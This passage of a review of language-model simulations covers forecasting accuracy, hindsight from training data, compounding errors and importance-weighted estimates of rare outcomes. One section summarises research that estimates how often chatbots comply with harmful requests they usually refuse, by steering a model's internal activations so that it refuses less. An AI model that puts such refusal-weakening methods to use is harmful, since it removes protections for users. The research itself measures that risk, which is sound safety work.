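To settle the questions that Payne's games raise, researchers would need to add a deadline to some of the experiment's games while keeping the story the same. Some games should also give Red a different kind of goal, such as keeping its population safe, because "Resolve the dispute on your terms" is close to an instruction to coerce. If nuclear use rises with both goals, merely having an assigned goal makes agents more aggressive. If it rises only with the goal of resolving the dispute, the content of the goal is responsible.

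Free-form moves also need a director, and a language model in that role could escalate the crisis by itself. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and argues that no wargame of this kind should inform policy without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. The experiment should therefore use the same fixed rules, or the same human judges, for both kinds of move.

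Finally, a test on one model can measure the effect of the design, but researchers need several models to measure how much the choice of model matters. League and Dawson put testing across models last in their research programme because it needs the most computing power. It is essential here because a deadline transformed GPT-5.2's behaviour and hardly affected Gemini's. Three models, two kinds of move, two kinds of goal, and games with and without a deadline make 24 combinations, or 1,200 games at 50 each. If nuclear use still depended on the model, researchers could test Panda and Reddie's explanation by training an open model on many more texts about de-escalation and running the same games again.

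### Telling a model what its answer is for

A simulation's purpose can steer its results even if no agent has a goal. The PIMMUR audit found that models can often work out what a study is about, but recognising the purpose doesn't necessarily change their answers. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) directly measured how answers changed, using a task where later events could show whether they had improved.

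In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of the calls in which large American companies discuss their results with investors, and rated each company's business sentiment for a given month from −1 to 1. Two prompts were identical except that one included a sentence disclosing that the score would later help to predict that month's stock returns. The sentence contained no information about the company, so a model that based its score only on the transcript should have given the same score with either prompt.

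Cao and colleagues then ranked the companies by score each month and calculated how much the top fifth outperformed the bottom fifth. The data ran from January 2022 to December 2024, and the model's knowledge cutoff was 1 October 2023. The average monthly gaps were:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose disclosed | 1.55% | 2.27% |
| Purpose withheld | 1.07% | 2.24% |
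| Advantage from disclosure (percentage points) | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The bottom row has the figures to compare. Markets behaved differently in the two periods, so the larger gaps after the cutoff don't mean the model had become better at reading transcripts. But both prompts were tested on the same markets, and disclosing the purpose helped only in months that the training data covered. If the extra sentence had made the model read more carefully, it should have kept helping after the cutoff.

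A separate analysis that adjusted for the companies' exposure to market swings gave the same result. The extra predictive power from disclosure was 0.68 before the cutoff and zero (standard error 0.14) after it, so the analysis would almost certainly have detected a later effect as large as the earlier one. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern when they used scores for competitive pressure to predict earnings, and when they repeated the stock-return test with Google's Gemini 2.5.

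The likely explanation is hindsight. The model had learned from its training data what happened to many of these companies, and the stated purpose made that knowledge relevant. For example, Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5, which writes out its reasoning, to score the sentiment at First Republic Bank as of April 2023, just before regulators seized the bank on 1 May. The reasoning mentioned the coming failure and the score was −0.55 when the prompt disclosed the purpose, but without that disclosure the reasoning discussed only the transcript and the score was 0.3.

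#### Why a warning against hindsight only half worked

Cao and colleagues tried to undo the effect by adding an instruction for the model to choose the score that would best predict returns, then act as a hostile auditor, look for places where that score relied on knowledge of the stock's actual performance, and correct it. This reduced the effect by about 45%, from 0.68 to 0.37, though the exact reduction is uncertain because the original estimate had a standard error of 0.30.

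They argue that no instruction could remove the rest. A model's knowledge of what happened to First Republic is spread across the same parameters that it uses to read the transcript, so it can't set that knowledge aside. To correct a score fully, the model would also have to know what score it would have given without the knowledge, and it has no way to find out. People have much the same difficulty when they try to remember how likely an election result seemed before they knew it.

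The instruction was also odd, because it kept the disclosed purpose and began by asking for the most predictive score. Leaving the purpose out is simpler, but it has to be left out of the whole conversation, not only the prompt for the score. In another test, that prompt didn't mention returns, but the model first saw a short exchange in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns. That exchange had about the same effect as disclosing the purpose outright (0.71). A researcher who discusses a project with a chatbot and then asks for the scores in the same conversation could produce this bias without noticing.

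These experiments scored documents rather than simulations, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a simulation. But suppose a team tests a crisis simulator on 50 past crises and tells every agent that the runs will be used to predict whether war broke out. The agents' descriptions of each government's mood could then lean toward what the model knows happened next. The simulator would score very well on the past crises, but the team would have no reason to expect the same accuracy on a new one.

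## Are simulations reliable when nobody steers them?

Removing every goal, deadline and hint from a prompt makes a simulation neutral, but its forecasts can still be wrong if the model is poorly calibrated. Language models now have an excellent record as forecasters, but that record comes from answering questions directly. Simulating events one step at a time is a different task, so the record doesn't settle whether simulated forecasts are reliable.

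### Forecasting without a simulation

In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. Entrants predicted things like the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and that the contest covers only four months.

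*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck, after leading by 20 a year earlier. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so choosing the best bots mattered. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

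A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It gives 50 points to a forecaster who answers 50% to everything and 100 to one who is always certain and always right. In October 2026 the best AI systems scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster (one of an elite group of human forecasters) scored 68.9, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The superforecasters had answered a different set of questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI systems have caught up. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, and it admits that its evidence from client projects is a small sample. Still, all three comparisons, which use different questions and scores, put the best AI systems level with or close to very good human forecasters.

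None of this required a simulated world. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model examine their reasoning. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, attributes the machines' advantage to how much research they can do. They can ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened.

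Such a system would look up how many standoffs like the border crisis ended in war. In a free run, war results from hundreds of small choices about what somebody says or does next, and unless the designer adds a check, nothing compares how often the runs end in war with how often it happened in history.

### How small errors grow

Suppose the real chance of war is 0.34% in each of twelve weeks, or 4% overall. If a model overstates the weekly chance by one percentage point, 15% of its runs will end in war. A forecaster who estimated the overall chance directly and was one point too high would answer 5%.

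Errors also affect later predictions. If a simulated minister resigns in week two but the real one doesn't, the model predicts every later meeting as if the minister were gone.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured this with records of human games of *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Each player writes secret orders for armies and fleets, and the rules resolve all the orders at once. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on past games to predict the next board. The model received every player's orders in one version of the task and only one player's in the other. The researchers also tried GPT-6-Sol, an OpenAI model, without extra training.

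| Share of boards predicted exactly | Every player's orders given | One player's orders given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, only rounds in which units move and fight | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with 16 times as much training data | 93.8% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |

The reason for the gap is visible in the formula for the prediction:

$$P(O \mid H, A^{i}) = \sum_{A^{-i}} P(A^{-i} \mid H, A^{i}) \; P(O \mid H, A^{i}, A^{-i})$$

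Here $O$ is the next board, $H$ is the game so far, $A^{i}$ is the known player's orders and $A^{-i}$ is everybody else's. The first factor is how the other players will act, and the second is how the board changes once everyone has acted. More training data made predictions of the second nearly perfect, as the 93.8% shows, but hardly improved predictions of the first.

Predicting all of the other players' choices at once is hard partly because there are so many. If a model could predict each of twenty units' orders with 90% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all twenty right only 12% of the time. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, predicted only 46% of the other players' orders. When Ni and colleagues applied the game's rules to its guesses, the whole board was correct in 0.1% of the rounds with movement. Using larger models, giving them longer histories,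 and showing them the messages that players had sent each other all helped little.

An exact match is a strict standard, though. If a player could reasonably attack either of two neighbours, even an ideal forecaster would often name the wrong one. The researchers also took only one prediction from each model, whereas a thousand unsteered runs would be spread over many possible moves. The 20.8% therefore shows that a single run is unlikely to match events in detail, but not that the share of runs ending in war would be wrong. On a more lenient score, which gives credit for each unit in the right place, Qwen3-8B got 84.3 out of 100 with one player's orders, only slightly more than the 81.5 from copying the old board.

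#### Five rounds, and twenty-four hours

The next test was a short simulation in which the model predicted five rounds in a row, starting each from its own last prediction. Given every player's orders, Qwen3-8B got the fifth board exactly right in 13.2% of 500 attempts. When the researchers corrected the board before each round, it was right 68.8% of the time. At that rate, five independent predictions would all be right 15% of the time, so the errors compounded about as much as simple arithmetic would suggest.

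With only one player's orders, none of the 500 attempts produced the correct fifth board. The more lenient score was 55.4, compared with 86.5 when the board was corrected each time. A crisis simulation is at a greater disadvantage because it normally isn't given even one government's real moves.

The second half of the study used Polymarket, a betting site where the price of a share can be read as the probability of an event. Models predicted prices hour by hour for a day, and also predicted the final price in a single step. Both methods had larger average errors (at least 1.02 cents) than assuming the price would not change (0.99 cents).

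The no-change assumption is a tough benchmark, because traders would already have acted on any movement that was easy to foresee. Direct forecasts also failed to beat it, so the result doesn't show that they are better than hour-by-hour simulation. Qwen3-8B predicted the direction of the price correctly slightly more often when it forecast the whole day directly (59%, against 57% hour by hour, with one trader's orders given). GPT-6-Luna, another OpenAI model, did much better hour by hour, because its direct forecasts too often predicted no price movement. The hourly method also had an advantage, since the researchers updated the real trading activity at every step. Over a single hour, the specially trained models beat the no-change assumption on a score for the whole range of possible price changes, so they had learned something about the market, but not enough to beat that assumption over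 a full day.

### Plans that work only inside the model

People often simulate a crisis to test a plan, and the missing opponents do more harm in that case. Ni and colleagues had a program play one country in Diplomacy and counted a game as a success if the country held at least as many supply centres after ten rounds as it started with. The program succeeded 65% of the time in the real game and 83% of the time inside Qwen3-8B, which had to imagine what the other six countries did. The orders from the simulated games succeeded 42% of the time when the researchers replayed them in the real game.

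Most of the false confidence came from the imagined opponents, who presumably resisted less than real ones. When the model received every player's orders, the success rate was 56% inside the model and 51% when the plans were replayed. Some loss is normal when a plan can't adapt to what opponents do, but that doesn't explain why the plans looked so good in the first place.

Comparing several plans can make this worse. As the program chose among more candidate moves, the predicted gain from the chosen move kept rising, but the actual gain didn't. With many candidates, the one that looks best is often the one the model overrated most. A ministry that simulates twenty responses to an ultimatum and picks the most successful should expect it to work less well than the simulation predicted, even if nobody favoured any of the twenty.

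### The same model with and without a simulation

The fairest test of whether simulation helps is to give one model the same questions with and without a simulation. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran this test on MiroFish, the open-source program whose users can insert events into a run.

Researchers built timelines of five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, an escalation of American tariffs and a harassment dispute at a university library. At 25 points in each timeline, a model was given everything up to that date and answered questions about what followed. For some questions it gave the probability that an event would happen within a certain period, and for others it gave a date. Answering 50% to every probability question would score 50 on that half of the test, and always guessing the middle of the period would score about 50 on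 the date half.

The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 75.0, and five others scored between 63.4 and 70.6. These models answered directly, so their scores don't measure simulation. MiroFish, which simulates a crowd of people, scored 63.1 when running on a model called Doubao, practically the same as the 63.4 Doubao scored on its own. A different program, which had copies of the model debate each other, lowered the score to 60.5.

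The scoring rewards overconfidence because it subtracts the size of the error rather than its square. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 58 points on average, and one who says 100% scores 70. Wang and colleagues rescored the answers with two standard rules that don't reward overconfidence and report that the models' ranking stayed the same.

They found that models answering directly overestimated the chance that whatever was dominating the news would continue in the near term. This could be a serious problem in a simulation. Making the error once leaves a forecast somewhat too high, but a simulation may repeat it at every step. Each escalation then becomes the news that the model expects to continue, and a crisis that would have died down in reality might end in war.

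In May 2026, the advertising group WPP tested whether MiroFish could predict the stock market. The tester builds prediction and simulation systems at Satalia, an AI company owned by WPP, so WPP has a stake in the subject, though it wasn't selling MiroFish or a direct rival in this test. Each morning the tester wrote a 4,000-character summary of the financial news and asked MiroFish whether the S&P 500 index would rise or fall. The tester also gave the same text to one of Google's Gemini models in a single call.

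WPP's *MiroFish: Is swarm intelligence worth the cloud bill?* reports only one complete day of results because of crashes and an exhausted memory quota. Both methods predicted that the index would fall, but it rose by 0.77%. Each method also picked five stocks as the day's biggest gainers, and none of the ten picks was in the actual top five. One day can't show how accurate either method is. The agreement between the methods is slightly more informative, and it fits SocietyBench's result, where the crowd's answers were about as good as the model's own.

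Neither test found any sign that a simulator beats its own base model, which it would have to do to show that simulation helps. A better simulator might still help, because a simulation could in principle reveal a chain of reactions that nobody would think of when asked for a number.

### Elections, and who reports the score

Aaru, a company that simulates populations of voters and consumers, is best known for predicting the result of a June 2024 Democratic primary in New York to within 371 votes. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) reported the prediction three months after the vote. Aaru later claimed to have also come within 2,000 votes of the result in New York's mayoral primary.

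An error of 2,000 votes in two million is a tenth of a percentage point, and even a good method can't usually be that precise. If a firm's forecasts of a vote share are usually off by about 3 points, about one in forty will still land within a tenth of a point, so one such forecast doesn't prove that the method is good. A firm that simulates many races can choose to talk about that one. To judge the method, a customer would need the whole list of forecasts, with proof that each was made before the count.

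Aaru's forecast of the 2024 presidential election is a better test for that reason. The news site Semafor arranged the forecast and published it on the eve of the vote. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) describes how Aaru created thousands of simulated voters from census and other demographic data. These simulated voters followed the news that real voters like them might see, then said how they would vote. Aaru forecast that Kamala Harris would win.

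Harris lost, and Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) found that Aaru had got most of its predictions wrong. Aaru, which sells its method, maintained that the method was still better than traditional polling. Its correct predictions included Trump's wins in Arizona, North Carolina and Georgia. Aaru had given him a 73% chance in Arizona and about 62% in each of the other two states, according to Semafor figures relayed in *AI predicts Harris’ victory over Trump* (2024) by the Russian state news agency TASS.

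The miss is weaker evidence than it looks. According to neuroflash, a competitor with an incentive to make Aaru look bad, the model gave Harris only a 50.5% chance of winning. If so, the forecast was nearly a coin toss, and one result reveals little about the model's accuracy. The wrong states don't count as separate failures, because a single misjudgment of the national mood would have affected all of them. Aaru's public record therefore includes two impressive hits and one miss, which is too little to tell whether its simulator is good or has been lucky.

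There is more evidence on whether simulated people start with the same opinions as real people. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) describes three surveys that Pew gave both to its panel of Americans and to "digital twins", simulated respondents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The two sets of results differed by 12 percentage points on average, and by 16 points among Republicans. Pew has a stake in the result because synthetic respondents might replace the surveys of real people it depends on, but its figures are detailed and come from three separate surveys.

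Pew's twins weren't a commercial product, and a company with better data might do better. But the twins only had to answer questions, without talking to each other or living through any events. A simulation built on such agents would start with errors of that size, before any more accumulated as it ran.

### What believability can establish

Investors value Aaru at nearly $1 billion, although the field has no common standard for measuring accuracy (Huxiu, *AI开始预测人类*, 2026). Academic simulations have the same problem. A 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg found that recent evaluations of simulations with language-model agents rely on some form of *believability*, according to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026). Typically, people read the agents' conversations and judge whether a human could have written them.

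Language models are trained to produce believable text, so they do well on tests of believability whether or not the events they describe are likely. In the border crisis, readers might find a cabinet meeting convincing whether it ends in a vote for war or a vote for talks, so their judgment doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two other claims that a simulation might support. To show that it *predicts*, its designers need to compare its output with what happened. To show that it *explains*, they also need evidence that the result came about in the same way as in the real world. A slide rule, for example, multiplies correctly, but not in the way most people do. A barometer predicts the weather well without causing it, so people can rely on it when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but they can't change the weather by moving its needle.

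This distinction matters most when a planner simulates something new. If a simulator had correctly predicted a hundred past elections, the planner would have good reason to trust its forecast of the next ordinary one. The planner would have less reason to trust its forecast of an election with untried voting rules, unless its agents reach decisions in somewhat the same way as voters.

### When the model already knows the ending

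When a designer tests a simulator on past events, the model's memory of its training data can steer the run. If a run goes from 2005 to 2006 and the training data cover both years, the model may at each step give a little more probability to words that fit what happened. This is like writing the ending into the prompt, except that the prompt looks neutral and the designer may not know that the run is being steered. The simulation then reaches the right answer through plausible steps and appears to have forecast it.

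Forecasting startups routinely test their systems on the past by giving a bot a snapshot of old information and seeing what it would have predicted. Hindustan Times describes this as wiping the bot's memory. The snapshot limits what the bot can look up, but it doesn't remove what the underlying model learned in training.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows isn't enough either. Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, developed a test of whether such instructions work. In one prompt, dated 15 May 2005, they give a model the US interest rate (3.0%), growth and inflation at that time, ask for the interest rate a year later, and forbid it to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. Kimi K2 reasoned from the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s and answered 5.0%, which was exactly the rate in May 2006.

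The reasoning was sensible, but nobody can tell from one forecast whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or remembered it. The *fake date test* therefore compares many forecasts made with the true date to many made with a date far beyond the model's release, such as 2045, while keeping the economic figures and the ban on later knowledge the same. A model that followed the ban would not use memories of 2006 in either case, so the two sets of forecasts should look alike. If the forecasts dated 2005 average 5.0% and those dated 2045 average 4.2% (invented figures), the date alone has changed the answer, and memory is the likely cause.

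None of the models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed. Memory may not be the whole explanation, since a model might treat a prompt dated 2045 as science fiction, or reasonably assume that the economy works differently by then. A model that passes could also still be remembering something the test didn't detect. But a failure is a good reason not to trust an accuracy score from that period. The same check would work for a simulated crisis. If runs end peacefully under the real date but often end in war under a false one, a historically correct ending isn't evidence of foresight.

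Memory doesn't always help this much. SocietyBench disguises its events by changing every name and shifting every date by up to 180 days. When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the probability scores rose by only one point on average. In the Polymarket study, GPT-6-Luna said it knew how 82% of the test markets had ended, and it was nearly always right about those. Yet it was no worse at predicting hourly prices in newer markets, whose outcomes it mostly didn't know. Knowing who won an election helps little in predicting hourly price changes, but it would help a great deal in a simulation that runs to election day. The experiments on disclosed purposes also showed that a model may draw on such knowledge more when the prompt makes it relevant.

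A second fake date test, which lets the model use everything up to the date of the forecast, checks for a subtler problem. Even a model that never looked ahead could make better forecasts for 2005 than for next year, because it has absorbed thousands of articles about the politics, personalities and worries of 2005 and has nothing comparable for next year. The tested models failed this test too, but since they had also failed the first one, they may have been looking ahead again. A crisis simulator has the same advantage when it replays a past crisis, because it can fill in details about the ministers and their quarrels that a short prompt leaves out. For a future crisis, it has only the details the designer included.

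## Can the effect of steering be measured and corrected?

Researchers can sometimes correct exactly for the effect of steering. In the border crisis, the director forced a war in every run, so the results no longer showed that war had a 4% chance without steering, or that 75% of wars in unsteered runs followed a collapse of the talks (route A). Researchers can recover both figures from the forced runs if they know how likely war was in each run just before the director stepped in.

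### Weighing the forced wars

On route A that chance was 15%. On route B, where the governments keep talking, it was 1.25%. So the researcher counts each forced war on route A as 0.15 of a war and each one on route B as 0.0125 of a war:

| | Route A | Route B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced wars | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each | 0.15 | 0.0125 | |
| Combined weight | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The average weight is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which is the chance of war in free runs. Route A has 30 of the total weight of 40, which is the correct 75%.

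These factors are *importance weights*. In general,

$$w(\text{run}) = \frac{p(\text{run})}{q(\text{run})}, \qquad \hat{P}(\text{war}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\text{run}_i)\, o_i$$

where $p$ is a run's probability without steering, $q$ is its probability with steering, and $o_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in war and 0 if it doesn't. A war on route A has probability $0.2 \times 0.15$ in free runs and $0.2 \times 1$ in forced ones, so the weight is 0.15.

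Reweighting works only if every war that could happen without steering can also happen with it. If unsteered wars on route A mostly begin with a skirmish at a checkpoint, but the director always starts them with a missile strike, reweighting can't recover the skirmishes because no steered war begins that way.

### When a few runs decide the estimate

Weights can also fail when steering makes an important route very rare without ruling it out. Suppose a director steers toward surprise attacks during negotiations, and sends only 0.5% of runs down route A instead of 20%, before forcing a war in all of them. A run on route A now has a weight of $(0.2/0.005) \times 0.15 = 6$, and a run on route B has a weight of about 0.01. The average over very many runs is still 0.04. But with 100 runs, there is a 61% chance that none takes route A, in which case the researcher reports a 1% chance of war. The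 estimate is 7% if one run takes route A (a 30% chance) and 13% if two do, so no set of 100 runs gives the correct 4%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that it can make an estimate collapse even when the steered runs contain many of the rare events. It is also hard to notice, because all 100 runs in the most likely case above have the same weight, which makes the 1% look very steady.

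Researchers can use steering for measurement if they design it with the weights in mind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

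To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, they made the model less inclined to refuse by adding a direction to its internal numbers, much as was done to make agents gamble in the lottery experiment. They drew answers from the altered model and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered model. To keep the weights under control, they mixed some of the original model's probabilities into every token, so that no answer became impossible. They could also hand the text back to the original model after the opening tokens, since the weight then stops changing. The results matched those from plain sampling, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

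A crisis simulation could borrow the second precaution by steering only the first week and letting the model write the rest freely.

### Copying promising runs and dropping the rest

Conditioning depends on the chance of war at each step. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained a second network to estimate it. "Monte Carlo" just means estimating something from random draws, and the "twist" is the network's score. The procedure goes like this:

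1. The program starts many runs from the same text and extends each by one token.
2. The network scores each unfinished run by its estimated chance of reaching the outcome.
3. Each run gets a weight that depends on how much its score has just risen or fallen: $w_t = \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)} \times \frac{\psi_t}{\psi_{t-1}}$, where $\psi_t$ is the new score, $\psi_{t-1}$ is the previous one, and $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities without and with steering.
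4. The program redraws the whole set in proportion to the weights, so it copies promising runs, some of them several times, and drops many of the others.
5. It repeats this until the runs end. In the last step, what actually happened replaces the score.
6. The average weights from all the steps, multiplied together, give the probability of the outcome.

Suppose the program does this just once in the border crisis, right after the fork. Each of the 200 runs on route A scores 0.15 and each of the 800 on route B scores 0.0125, so the average score is 0.04. Redrawing gives about 750 runs on route A and 250 on route B, which is the mix that conditioning calls for. About 113 of the route A runs and 3 of the route B runs then end in war. Each run that ends in war counts as 1 divided by its last score, and each peaceful run counts as 0, so the average across all 1,000 runs is about 1. The estimated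 probability of war is therefore about $0.04 \times 1 = 0.04$.

The scores don't have to be accurate, because errors in them make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. If the network's estimate of the chance of war on route A were double the true value, the first average would be 0.07 and the second about 0.57, and their product would still be 0.04.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on a small model that writes children's stories, with a toxic story as the rare outcome. Plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find toxic stories. Copying and dropping runs gave an accurate estimate with enough runs. Also using the scores to choose the next token took far fewer runs, and copying and dropping then made no further difference.

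The estimated probability of the chosen outcome can be checked by comparing two estimates of its logarithm. The ordinary procedure gives a value that is too low on average. If the researcher has one genuine example of the outcome, such as an unsteered run that ended in war, a variant that always keeps that run gives a value that is too high on average. When the two averages are close, the true value must be close to both. This is a better check than reading the runs for plausibility, but it can't be done without a genuine example.

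### How much the newest method gains

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that needs no trained scorer and never alters the model's probabilities. The method comes from physics, where researchers use it to study rare events such as protein folding. At intervals, the program groups unfinished runs that seem to have similar prospects, then copies runs so that each group has about the same number. The copies in a group share its total weight equally, so the group's share of the probability stays the same.

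In the border crisis, route A would get 500 runs with a weight of 0.0004 each, and route B would get 500 runs at 0.0016 each. About 75 runs on route A and 6 on route B would end in war, and their weights would add up to about $0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04$.

This produces 81 wars instead of 40, but the standard error falls only from 0.62 to 0.54 percentage points, about as much as it would with 320 extra free runs. The improvement is small because the few wars on route B count four times as much as the others, and their number varies a lot by chance.

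The measured gains are modest too. Liu and colleagues used the same children's-story model, and first drew more than a million stories to find out how often a toxic one occurs. For one opening, the answer was 2.19 in 100,000. Each method then made 40 separate estimates from 14,336 samples each:

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Error | Estimates of zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
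| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 3.21 | 47% | 23% | not given |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 2.87 | 31% | 25% | not given |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 1.79 | 18% | 95% | 0.21× |
| Weighted ensemble, groups by toxicity so far | 0.27 | 88% | 18% | 23.6× |
| Weighted ensemble, groups by the model's internal state, then toxicity | 1.97 | 10% | 18% | 2.5× |

A gain of 2.5 means plain sampling would need 2.5 times as many samples for the same precision. Informative groups gave reported gains of about 1 to 7 for this opening and another, while random groups were worse than no groups.

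The gain of 23.6 in the fourth row is misleading. The gain depends on how closely the repeated estimates agree, and these agreed on a figure 88% too low. This is consistent with the proof that the method is right on average, because a rare repeat with an enormous estimate would raise the average to the correct value, and the 40 repeats evidently didn't include one. Without the million stories to compare against, a researcher would probably have picked this version as the best.

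Choosing the groups well is hard. For the same opening, Liu and colleagues tried 32 ways of using the model's internal state, and the errors ranged from 10% to 209%. Even for the version in the last row, the standard deviation of a single estimate was larger than the estimate itself. Errors were smaller, between 6.5% and 25.6%, on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where the events were more common.

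A weighted ensemble has a practical advantage for crisis simulations when a team changes its question after finishing its runs. The team may decide, for example, that it should have asked about any exchange of fire, not just war. Runs steered toward war contain few skirmishes, so weighting them gives a poor estimate for the new question. When Liu and colleagues loosened their definition of toxicity in this way for another opening, the error of twisted sequential Monte Carlo rose from 7.5% to 61%, while the weighted ensemble's error stayed below 4%.

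All these methods return zero if no run reaches the outcome. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to avoid this problem, using very small models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extended it to the rare output, so they didn't need an example of that output. This method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling generally did better.

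For an outcome as common as 4%, a thousand free runs are simpler than any of this and good enough.

### Exact about the model

Even a perfect correction for steering recovers only the probability that the model gives to an outcome, including any error in it. Suppose a model's unsteered runs end in war 15% of the time, when the real chance is 4%. Steering every run to war and then weighting the runs perfectly will still give an estimate of 15%.

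The result also applies only to the prompt that was tested. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A corrected figure for the border crisis may therefore be precise to a tenth of a percentage point and still change greatly if someone rewrites the opening paragraph.

### Steering with no known weight

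With an open model, researchers can also weight runs to correct for a goal in the prompt, but this works poorly for long runs. Each run's weight is the probability of its text without the goal divided by the probability with it, and small differences per token multiply as the text gets longer. If the goal raises or lowers the probability of each token by about 2%, at random, then after 10,000 tokens, 1,000 weighted runs contain only about as much information as 18 unsteered ones. If the difference is 5% per token, a handful of runs has nearly all the weight.

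It is also hard to decide what the prompt without steering would be. Real governments have goals, and if the designer deletes Red's goal from the border wargame, the model generates one. The calculation can convert runs with one goal into runs with another, but the designer needs some other way to decide which goal is right.

So designers mostly have to measure this kind of steering by experiment. The most direct test is to delete the instruction and run the simulation again. If the model fills the resulting gap by itself, designers can reverse the instruction instead, as in the telephone game, to see how far the result can move. Large effects take fewer runs to detect than small ones. About 20 runs with the instruction and 20 without are usually enough to detect a jump in the chance of war from 4% to 40%, but detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 550 of each.

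Deleting one thing at a time can also miss steering completely. If a goal or a deadline alone is enough to produce war in 40% of runs, deleting just one of them leaves the rate at 40%. It returns to 4% only when both are deleted.

#### Changing the format, and changing the model

Some steering comes from choices that nobody would think to delete. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They described every agent as strategic and wanting the highest payoff, but wrote the description as plain prose, bullet points or a table. They ran each version 30 times.

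GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet points than with the prose. The largest gap between formats was 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. A team that tested its simulation only on DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter.

Other changes had much smaller effects. Presenting the history of the game differently usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. In a simulated social network with 100 agents, changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference, but showing them ten posts at a time instead of five slightly increased the share of interactions between agents who agreed.

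The 76-point difference between the two formats is a problem for the whole idea of correction. Neither format obviously favours cooperation, so there is no reason to treat one as the free run and the other as steered. If the border crisis simulation behaved like this, its result should be reported as a range across formats, and a very wide range would mean that the simulation had no usable answer.

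#### Purpose, later events and discarded runs

Hiding the simulation's purpose from the agents is easy, and comparing those runs with a second batch in which the purpose is stated shows how much stating it changes the results. But if the agents recognise the set-up anyway, both batches are steered, and the comparison won't show the full effect.

Scoring forecasts on events after the knowledge cutoff is the only one of these checks that compares the simulation with the world. It detects both hindsight and poor calibration, but it is slow for rare events. Suppose a simulator gives a 4% chance of war to each of 50 new crises when the real chance is 8%. The expected number of wars is four, but there is a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer, which would make the simulator look well calibrated.

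Publishing the prompts lets outsiders repeat all of these tests. Publishing the number of discarded runs is of limited help. In the earlier example of a time limit, 1,000 runs produced 36 wars and 480 peaceful endings, and the other 484 never finished. From these counts, a reader can tell only that the true share of wars is between 3.6% (if none of the unfinished runs would have ended in war) and 52% (if all of them would have).

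Researchers can correct for this by keeping the unfinished runs and letting a random sample of them continue. If 100 of them finish and none ends in war, the rate of war among all 484 is probably below 3%, so the overall chance of war is probably at most about 5%.

### What a robustness audit would catch

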